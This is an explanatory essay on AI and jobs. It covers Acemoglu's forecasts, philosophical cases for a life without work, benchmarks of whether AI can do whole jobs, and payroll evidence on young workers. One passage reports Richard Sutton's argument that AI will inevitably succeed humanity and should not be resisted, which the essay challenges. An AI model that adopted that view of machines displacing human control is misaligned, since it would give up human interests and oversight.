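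### Acemoglu's conditional forecast

Acemoglu is known for low estimates of what AI will do to jobs, and the Carnegie Endowment groups him with Narayanan and Kapoor as "the patient". In 2025 he expected AI to affect only about 5 per cent of jobs. He told MIT, in an interview covered by Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025), that AI could automate or greatly assist about 20 per cent of the economy, but that much of this would not be profitable. The 5 per cent figure implies that firms would find AI worth using for about a quarter of that work. He did not expect any existing occupation to disappear within five or ten years.

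He called these figures "just guesses" at the time. In Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, he describes the estimate as "no more than a guesstimate", based on how AI might develop through the second half of the 2020s. The result depends heavily on costs. If AI became cheap enough to make all of the 20 per cent profitable, the same calculation would give a figure four times as high, even if AI gained no new capabilities.

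Acemoglu has also estimated that AI will cause net job losses of "less than, say, 2-4%" over five years, mainly in routine office work, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). Lehman's *Why AI (Probably) Won’t Take Your Job* (2026) cites a survey in which 6,000 chief executives in four countries expected AI to reduce employment by only 0.7 per cent over three years. Economists' estimates vary much more widely, from minus 20 to plus 25 per cent in a London School of Economics review of 74 studies, according to Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen*.

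In October 2026, Acemoglu sounded much gloomier. According to NDTV Profit, he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that in a worst case, unemployment could triple within ten years if businesses and governments do nothing. The American rate was about 4.1 per cent, so tripling would bring it to roughly 12 per cent, close to the figure in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

He went further in an interview with the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. Life.ru's *Работы не будет* reports his warning that if the industry comes even close to superintelligence, the labour market will disappear, and only manual workers, specialised engineers and entrepreneurs will remain. Tatar-inform's *Нобелевский лауреат спрогнозировал исчезновение рынка труда из-за развития ИИ* adds that he thinks this threat could arise within ten years. Manual workers are a large part of any labour force, so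 he seems to mean the end of most office work, not of all employment.

These statements cover overlapping periods, but they are consistent if the low figures describe what he expects and the high ones what he fears. He also doubts that AI companies are on course for superintelligence. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he suggests that they may be producing "distorted intelligence" instead, because real intelligence is general and well adapted to its surroundings. He gives no probability for the alternative, so it is unclear how likely he thinks office jobs are to disappear.

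Acemoglu's forecasts all reflect his belief that the outcome depends on what companies choose to build. In Conversations with Tyler, he gives the example of car factories. Japanese, South Korean and, to some extent, German manufacturers redesigned jobs when they brought in robots, which created many new tasks for workers. American manufacturers did less of this, and he says wages fell quite a bit for workers whose tasks, such as welding and painting, were taken over by robots.

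Cowen was unconvinced, and asked how often automation had lowered overall real wages in any rich country since the war. He noted that the American labour share had fallen only from 62 to 60 per cent on a measure that includes pay in stock. Acemoglu answered that wages grew because automation came with new tasks, so the overall record can't show what automation would do alone. He is probably right, but Cowen's point still suggests that economies have usually created those tasks without anyone planning it.

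Acemoglu doesn't want to rely on that happening again. He, Autor and Simon Johnson, who shared the Nobel prize with him, call for "pro-worker AI" that would make people's expertise more useful, much as a calculator helps a mathematician. At an event covered by Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper* (2026), Johnson proposed government prizes like the $1 million one that set off the development of self-driving cars in 2004. Autor said they wanted to change the direction of AI, not slow it down.

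Taxes may currently encourage firms to replace workers with machines. Asianet Newsable's *AI will only replace 5% of human jobs in next decade* (2026) describes a post summarising Acemoglu's view that the United States taxes labour at over 25 per cent and capital at close to zero. At those rates, a worker paid $100 costs $125 with tax, so a firm saves money by replacing her with a machine that costs $110, even though the machine costs more before tax. Taxing labour and capital equally would remove that incentive, but the firm would still save money by replacing her with a machine that costs $10.

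Better tools can help her only while she adds something the machine can't do as well alone. A superintelligence with a capable body might leave her nothing to add except being human. Pro-worker AI is therefore a plan for the years before superintelligence, or for avoiding it. Acemoglu seems to see it in much the same way, judging by his warning in *Der Spiegel*.

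## The optimistic case for life without work

Some optimists accept that a superintelligence with capable robots might leave no work that anyone would pay people to do. They think this could be good, as long as everyone gets a share of what the machines produce. Most of them think governments can solve the loss of income, and they worry more about what people would do all day and whether it would be worth doing.

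### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes was confident that abundance was coming but worried about how people would handle the leisure. He thought the struggle for subsistence had shaped human instincts so deeply that people freed from it might suffer a general "nervous breakdown". He saw early signs of this among well-off wives in England and America, who no longer needed to cook or clean and had found nothing they enjoyed more. In his view, most rich people without duties or ties had also failed at leisure.

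Keynes proposed sharing out whatever work remained. He thought three hours a day would keep most people contented, so a fifteen-hour week might put off the problem of how to fill their free time "for a great while". He joked that the "purposive" man, who always looks to the future, loves neither his cat nor its kittens, only the kittens' kittens. He hoped that people would instead learn to enjoy the present and stop admiring the love of money.

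Living standards rose much as Keynes predicted, but full-time workers in rich countries still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he expected. Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this to the well-off taking most of the benefit of higher productivity since then. Keynes's own essay says people's desire to outdo their neighbours might have no limit, which could also explain the long hours. On either account, a richer economy doesn't automatically give people more free time.

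Keynes's remedy, a fifteen-hour week, also assumes that machines will leave some work for people. If machines do everything that needs doing, people who want three hours of work a day will have to invent it.

### Danaher's case against work

John Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people should try to speed up the end of work because work is bad for most people most of the time. He defines work as anything people do for pay.

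Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) criticises the system of work, though it does not deny that many people like their jobs. He argues that taking a job is usually sensible for each person, but most people end up worse off when everyone does so. In his view, employers have arbitrary power over their workers, jobs are insecure, pay is very unequal, and people think about work even at home. He believes technology is making all of this worse.

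The book also relies on a Gallup survey that found only 15 per cent of workers worldwide "engaged" by their work. Dublin Review of Books' *What are we going to do?* (2019) objects that such surveys force people to give one answer to a complicated question. Even an accurate figure would not show that the other 85 per cent would be happier without a job. Better employment law and stronger unions might fix much of what Danaher dislikes about work, so he also needs to argue that life without work would be better than life with decent work.

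Danaher himself points out a difficulty with that claim. Machines good enough to do all the dull jobs could probably also do scientific research and relieve suffering, which are among the most satisfying things people do. One solution would be for people to merge with technology to keep up with the machines. Danaher calls this the cyborg utopia, but he thinks it might never be practical and, if it were, could draw people back into working for a living.

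Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people leave the important work to machines and spend their time on friends, family and games. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, could get the ball into the hole by carrying it there, but they accept rules that require a club because they want to play. Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning it serves no larger purpose.

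A game can be trivial and still produce real skill, friendship and joy. A master chess player spends years learning to do something difficult well, and Danaher thinks this kind of devotion to a craft is one of the best things in human life. Having to earn money from a craft tends to spoil it, because a furniture maker who needs to sell tables may have to make them quickly and badly. Blacksmiths who forge swords by hand are already close to playing a game, since nobody needs the swords and a machine could make them more cheaply.

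Critics might call this a lesser life. Danaher replies that if machines are better at relieving suffering, people who insist on helping may get in the way, so they may have a duty to stand aside. He compares them to someone who insists on driving when self-driving cars are safer. His argument would justify some of the exclusion that other writers fear. By his reasoning, the hospital doctor who could no longer practise without the software would have no complaint if the rule saved lives.

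Danaher also hopes that people freed from work would spend more time on politics, as the leisured classes of Greece and Rome did. But those classes also had power, and other people, many of them slaves, did the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people without work to lose much of their power, which would leave them with little influence over politics however much time they spent on it.

### When nothing needs doing

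A retired doctor still has practical reasons to do things. She runs to stay healthy, studies Italian so she can speak it, and cooks because she needs to eat. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. In that condition, tiny machines could keep her fit while she slept, and a change to her brain could give her Italian without a lesson.

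Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and the loss of every practical reason to act "deep redundancy". Hammerton (2024) writes in a review of *Deep Utopia* that Bostrom regards shallow redundancy as a fairly superficial problem. His solution is a culture that teaches people to enjoy leisure, with education in things like art, nature, sport and conversation.

Deep redundancy undermines part of that solution, because many hobbies also have a practical point. Bostrom replies that life could still be full of pleasure and beauty, and that AI could design challenges that give people what he calls "artificial purpose". Some philosophers, including Thaddeus Metz, think a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people in his utopia would have more opportunity to do than people today.

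Hammerton admires the discussion but finds it incomplete. Bostrom suggests that pleasure could make up for a loss of meaning, but he doesn't say how much pleasure that would take. He also offers a theory on which lives in utopia are meaningful, but he doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Another reviewer, Chace, doubts the premise that problems will run out, since every problem people have solved so far has revealed several new ones. That doubt is reasonable, but a superintelligence might solve the new problems too.

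Deep redundancy also requires much more than the end of jobs. A society could automate every occupation long before people could learn Italian in their sleep, so most arguments about work concern the problem that Bostrom considers superficial.

### Amodei on meaning

Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that hardly anyone is the world's best at anything, and few people seem to mind. He enjoys trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain even though someone else is far faster, and he sees no reason why it should matter if the faster cyclist is an AI. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships anyway. He adds that hunter-gatherers might have found modern life pointless because it lacks hunting and its rituals, so people today may be equally bad at imagining what their descendants will care about.

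The cycling example is convincing about hobbies but less so about jobs, because a mediocre nurse can accept not being the best in the world only as long as her patients still need her. Amodei acknowledges that people may now get meaning from the economic value they produce. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that society will have to break the link between economic value and self-worth, and that it may handle the change badly. He also fears that an AI might tell people what to do and say at every moment, giving them good lives without freedom or pride. As the head of an AI company, he has an interest in believing that people will adapt, but raising these worries goes against that interest.

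### Machines as heirs

A few writers go further and would accept a future that belongs to machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), takes a similar view. He laid out his reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

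- No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide on everyone's behalf to stop.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level.
- The most intelligent beings around will, over time, gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed present-day humanity. He thinks people can choose to see the machines as their children and be proud of them. He also sees a moral reason not to resist. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

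Patel accepts the four steps but, unlike Sutton, takes no comfort from them. The Nazis were human too, he says, and nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of Nazis just because they were relatives. Whether AI counts as family therefore matters less than what it would do. Parents try to make their children honest without planning their whole lives, and Patel wants people to do the same with AI.

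Sutton replies that most people have never had much influence over who controls governments or atom bombs, and that it would be presumptuous to expect the whole future to go the way humans want. He also wants any change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, since people couldn't refuse it.

The main objection to Sutton's view is that it gives up human interests. A universe full of brilliant machines might be good from some cosmic standpoint and still be a disaster for the people living when it arrives. His argument is also about who will hold power, so even if all four steps are true, they do not show that the outcome would be good. Danaher and Amodei want machines to work for people, and their arguments do not depend on Sutton's.

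### The achievement gap

Danaher raised a problem for his own side in a paper with the philosopher Sven Nyholm. When AI does the important part of a task, people can claim less credit for the result. They call this an "achievement gap". *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to their paper, describes this gap as the reverse of the better-known "responsibility gap", in which it is unclear whom to blame when a machine does harm.

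On their account, an achievement is greater if the result is valuable, if the person brought it about by more than luck, if it took effort or commitment, and if she did it freely. Suppose a doctor spends a week working out that her patient has a rare disease, and the patient recovers. Her colleague approves the same diagnosis for his own patient after software makes it in a second. His patient recovers too, but the software did nearly everything that would have earned him credit. He may have kept his job and his salary, so an achievement gap can arise without unemployment.

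*Workplace automation without achievement gaps* argues that this worry is far less serious than the general concerns about automation and rests on conceptual ambiguities. One might add that teams already share credit, and that surgeons don't seem to feel diminished by good anaesthetists. But surgeons contribute a great deal to a successful operation, while a person who only approves software's decisions may contribute nothing that matters.

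Games solve half of the problem. Their rules can ban machines, so the winner of a human chess tournament has earned her win. But by Danaher's definition the win serves no larger purpose, whereas the doctor who found the rare disease earned the credit and also saved a life. Still, the patient would presumably choose the quicker diagnosis, and it would be strange to delay diagnoses so that doctors could take pride in making them.

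### What happens to people who stop working

The gloomiest evidence comes from studies of unemployment. In *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health*, Paul and Moser (2009) combined the results of more than 200 studies comparing people with and without jobs, and found that 34 per cent of the unemployed had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of the employed. The average gap in distress was about half a standard deviation, so a typical unemployed person was more distressed than about 70 per cent of people with jobs. Distressed people are more likely to lose their jobs, but studies that followed the same people over time suggest that unemployment also causes distress.

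Retirement looks very different from unemployment, although retired people don't have jobs either. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb used a long-running German survey to follow people who went straight from unemployment to retirement. Their days changed little, but they became substantially more satisfied with their lives. The researchers attribute this to society expecting unemployed people, but not pensioners, to work. If so, part of the misery of unemployment is shame, which might fade in a society where nobody had a job.

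Lottery wins come closer to testing the effect of money without the shame. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect had not worn off, but it was small, about 0.04 standard deviations per $100,000. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller still. An earlier study of Swedish winners found that their yearly earnings fell by only about 1 per cent of the prize, so most evidently kept working.

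Danaher cites trials of basic income, a regular payment with no conditions attached, as evidence that people given free money don't become idle but invest in themselves and their families. A large American trial since then supports only the claim that they don't become idle. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others to receive $50. Those who got $1,000 worked one or two hours a week less than the others. They spent much of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers found little sign that they studied more.

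An experiment in Bangladesh's refugee camps separates the effects of work from those of money better than any of these studies. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to receive paid work, the same amount in cash without work, or neither. Work improved their well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66 per cent of those with work were willing to continue for a time without pay. Refugees in the camps have few legal ways to earn a living, so being jobless is normal there, which makes it harder to attribute the benefit of work to escaping the shame of joblessness.

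Even so, a refugee camp is a poor model of a rich society. People there have lost their homes and often their relatives, and almost any activity might help. The other groups also differ from people in a world of superintelligence. The unemployed live among people who have jobs, pensioners can look back on a career, and participants in a three-year trial know that they will need a job again. Lottery winners can still find someone at a hospital or a school who could use their help. In every case, their money also comes from other people's work or buys things that other people make.

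If shame causes most of the harm of unemployment, studies of unemployed people exaggerate how bad a jobless society would be. But the studies may understate the harm if people suffer mainly because nobody needs them, since unemployed people can still hope that somebody will need them later.

### Income, esteem and being useful

A job can give people an income, the respect of others and the knowledge that they are useful. The optimists address some of these needs better than others.

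On income, they mostly assume an answer. Danaher calls replacing lost pay theoretically easy, though perhaps difficult in practice, and his virtual utopia depends on it, because nobody can spend a life on chess without food and a home. Amodei finds the economic question harder than the question of meaning. He suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution, and that nobody has yet imagined the rest. (Whether people without work could keep such an income is also a question about political power.)

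They are much more persuasive about esteem. People already win respect as amateur athletes, gardeners and choir singers, and the evidence from the German pensioners suggests that losing a job hurts less when nobody expects you to have one. Some people would still do badly, because respect for winning depends on other people losing, but that is true of careers too. A society with thousands of games would at least offer more ways to be good at something.

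The optimists' weakest answer is to people's need to be useful to others. Danaher would leave relieving suffering to machines, and Bostrom would have people appreciate good things they had no part in producing. The philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty, interviewed in Farsight's *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away*, thinks people need work partly because it binds communities together. A chess club also brings people together, but its members don't depend on one another as the doctors and nurses on a hospital ward do.

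Amodei's appeal to relationships is the best reply available, because a child wants her own father, not the most skilled one. But it applies only to people who already care about one another, and perhaps not to everything they do for one another. Amodei writes that when his sister was ill during a pregnancy, she found that Claude, his company's AI, had a better bedside manner than the people treating her. Nurses and bus drivers can now be useful to strangers every day, and none of these writers explains what would replace that.

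## Can AI do whole jobs?

The hopes for life without work and the fears of collapsing wages both assume that AI will be able to do whole jobs. Most tests of AI cover single tasks, and AI can do well on those and still fail at a job that combines them. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, each of which relies on the one before, and AI gets each task right 90 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, it gets through all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. A person who checked every step could prevent most of the failures, but the checking would still be work for a person. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected machines to master every task decades before every occupation, perhaps for a similar reason.

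### Tasks measured in hours

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates each agent's success to the time people needed. One way to write such a curve is

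p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person t hours, and b measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. If b is 1, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 8 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of only 2 hours. A headline about time horizons therefore means little unless it gives the success rate.

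A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its 50 per cent horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore not fix many of its failures.

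To find the point where an agent starts to fail, METR needs tasks that are too hard for it, and by early 2026 METR was running out of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours from its existing tasks were unreliable. Adding harder tasks is expensive because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than $1 million.

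In November 2026, METR published a new version that includes much longer tasks, though METR has only estimated how long people would need for them (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

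METR's week-long tasks differ from a week of someone's job. METR times people who are new to the project, and someone who knew it well might finish far sooner. METR's original tasks also came with clear instructions and a solution that a computer could mark. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that they rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, because a model that can finish a day's programming is more of a threat to programmers than one that can finish only a minute's. But we can't tell from the graph how far the same progress extends to work that is hard to mark.

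Progress may well be slower on tasks that need judgement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by checking their answers automatically. METR's update therefore includes some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. For that rating to be consistent with the staff's view of the designs, the bar must be lower than usefulness, but the improvement suggests that models' judgement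 is getting better too.

### Work that somebody paid for

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to real employment because its tasks are projects that clients once paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI built the index. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page counts 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Scale AI says the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

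When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of its freelance jobs. Within a year, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the figure at 16.1 per cent. Some of that increase may come from the later agents' setup rather than from better models. They had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticised their drafts. The gain is still real, because an employer could provide all of that too.

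A time horizon can be a poor guide to how well a model does other kinds of work. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, which is about as long as the median freelance project takes a person. If horizons applied to all remote work, the model should have completed roughly half of the projects, but it completed 4 per cent. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the index doesn't fall as projects take people longer. For example, agents still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

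Even a successful agent may not be cheap. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent all of that every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, because about five out of six attempts fail. That is an upper limit, and AI prices are falling fast, but the client must also pay somebody to work out which attempt succeeded. This checking is a bottleneck task, at least for now. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, although its 3D model was crude. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25 per cent.

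AI does much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks, which come from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Experts compare a model's work with that of a person in the occupation. In later results, they judged the top model's work to be as good as the person's or better in roughly 74 per cent of comparisons.

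GDPval tests one piece of work at a time, which probably explains much of the gap between 74 and 16 per cent. It covers occupations including concierges and police supervisors, but a concierge who can only write an excellent restaurant guide can't run a hotel's front desk.

Scores drop again when work has several connected steps. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. Anthropic instead estimates how much of each occupation Claude can perform, giving more weight to important tasks and to those at which Claude usually succeeds. By this estimate, Claude can do much of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. But an employer still needs somebody to do the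 rest, unless it doesn't matter or another employee can take it on.

All of these tests take place on a computer, so even perfect scores would not show whether a robot could lift a patient.

### The job of an AI researcher

AI research is perhaps the fairest test of whether AI can take over a whole job. Nearly all of the work happens on computers, and AI companies have the newest models before anyone else, employ people who know how to use them, and badly want to automate the research.

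In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which work Claude was leading. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An intervention could be anything from answering a simple question to rescuing the project, so the figure doesn't show how much work the people did.

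According to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

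When OpenAI surveyed its researchers about what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. They may have overstated this, since nobody had to act on the answer. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days.

When agents speed up one part of research, the slower parts limit how much faster the whole can go, a rule known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the constraint at Anthropic is now people's ability to review what Claude writes. If writing code takes 80 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 28 per cent as long as before (20 for everything else and 8 for the code). Even if writing code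 took no time, the project could go only five times faster. To go beyond that, AI has to do the reviewing and choosing as well, but OpenAI's records showed that agents spent only a tiny fraction of their output on high-level planning.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures from inside the companies to argue that the famous graphs are badly misleading. He calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success on real tasks only when those tasks take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's measurements to newer models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the difference arises because METR times outsiders, and a company's own researcher may finish a task up to ten times faster. That would still leave a threefold gap at OpenAI, so Naam's main point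 holds.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested judgement more directly. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had a similar outcome. Two papers is a very small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of other people's answers to their own questions. Still, unlike an automatic test, these judges knew what a good answer needed.

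AI can evidently speed up research a great deal before it can do any one researcher's whole job. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. But staff told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that it made few contributions fully autonomously.

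The cause of the speed-up is disputed. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also thinks that neither a hiring spree nor a single breakthrough could explain why the speed-up has lasted. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most convincing.

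### When AI might manage it

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. By Naam's account, in the scenario's fast version AI can complete software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take them more than a year by the end of 2027. The project's leaders have since revised their forecasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks events are moving faster than in the scenario. He points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that research at Anthropic doubled in speed several months earlier than it does in *AI 2027*. Naam thinks the scenario overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than a hundred. Both could be right, since AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks.

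An expert panel surveyed in spring 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gave a much later date. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could automate all of its programming decades before AI met that standard, so the 2027 and 2050 dates differ partly because they are forecasts of different things.

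The dates also depend on the length of task AI can do now and, more heavily, on how fast that length doubles. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. If AI can now do 40-hour tasks and that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 500 hours in about 13 months, near the end of 2027. From Naam's 16 minutes, reaching 500 hours at the same rate would take until early 2030, so a starting point 150 times lower adds only about two years. Naam argues, however, that progress on real tasks is much slower than the graphs would suggest. OpenAI's figures cover too few months to show which rate will last.

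A good test of whether AI can do a whole job would put an AI system in one for six months, with colleagues who disagree, priorities that change and some problems that nobody has noticed yet. Longer tests with tidy instructions won't settle the question. During the six months, no one would correct the system or quietly redo its work. If the people who relied on that work judged it at least as good as a competent employee's, and the same thing happened in many different jobs, it would be very hard to argue that AI can do only individual tasks.

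## Do employment data show displacement?

AI can reduce employment before it can do a whole job. If software does half the work of five junior accountants, their firm may manage with three, and the easiest way to cut the other two positions is not to replace people who leave. Economists have looked for such job losses since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The American labour market as a whole shows no sign of mass displacement. PJ Media's *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026) quotes official figures showing that employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026 and that unemployment fell to 4.1 per cent. Layoffs were low even in office-based industries. The information sector, which includes much of the technology industry, has been cutting jobs since late 2022, but high interest rates and changes in demand after the pandemic may explain the cuts. The main dispute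 is about whether AI is displacing people in their early twenties.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million employees. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths with workers of the same age in the other three.

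Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. If both groups had started at the same size, the exposed group would have ended about 19 per cent smaller than the other. This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19 per cent is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost a job. If each group starts with 100 people and ten who would have become programmers become electricians instead, the groups end up with 90 and 110, a gap of 18 per cent, although everyone has work. In the ADP sample, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 per cent. That is still a poor result, because employment grew in every older age group.

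The gap comes from firms hiring fewer newcomers into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Layoff counts miss this change because they exclude people who were never hired, such as a graduate who never gets a first job in software.

Some of the evidence points to AI in particular. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the work from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Young workers' employment fell in the occupations with the most automation, but not in those where people mostly used AI as an aid. The fall was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. The results changed little when the researchers left out technology firms or computer occupations, or when they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

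Other results are less favourable to the AI explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so the effect of AI is hard to separate from anything else that hurt graduates, such as schooling lost during the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. They point out that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so the two figures give a range for that effect.

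Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, of which 13 reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 are harder to explain as the end of a temporary boom, because that decline should have stopped once employment returned to its old level in late 2022.

Perhaps the biggest weakness of the ADP evidence is that a national survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, where the true gap could easily be zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points) and differ most in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of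 the difference. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

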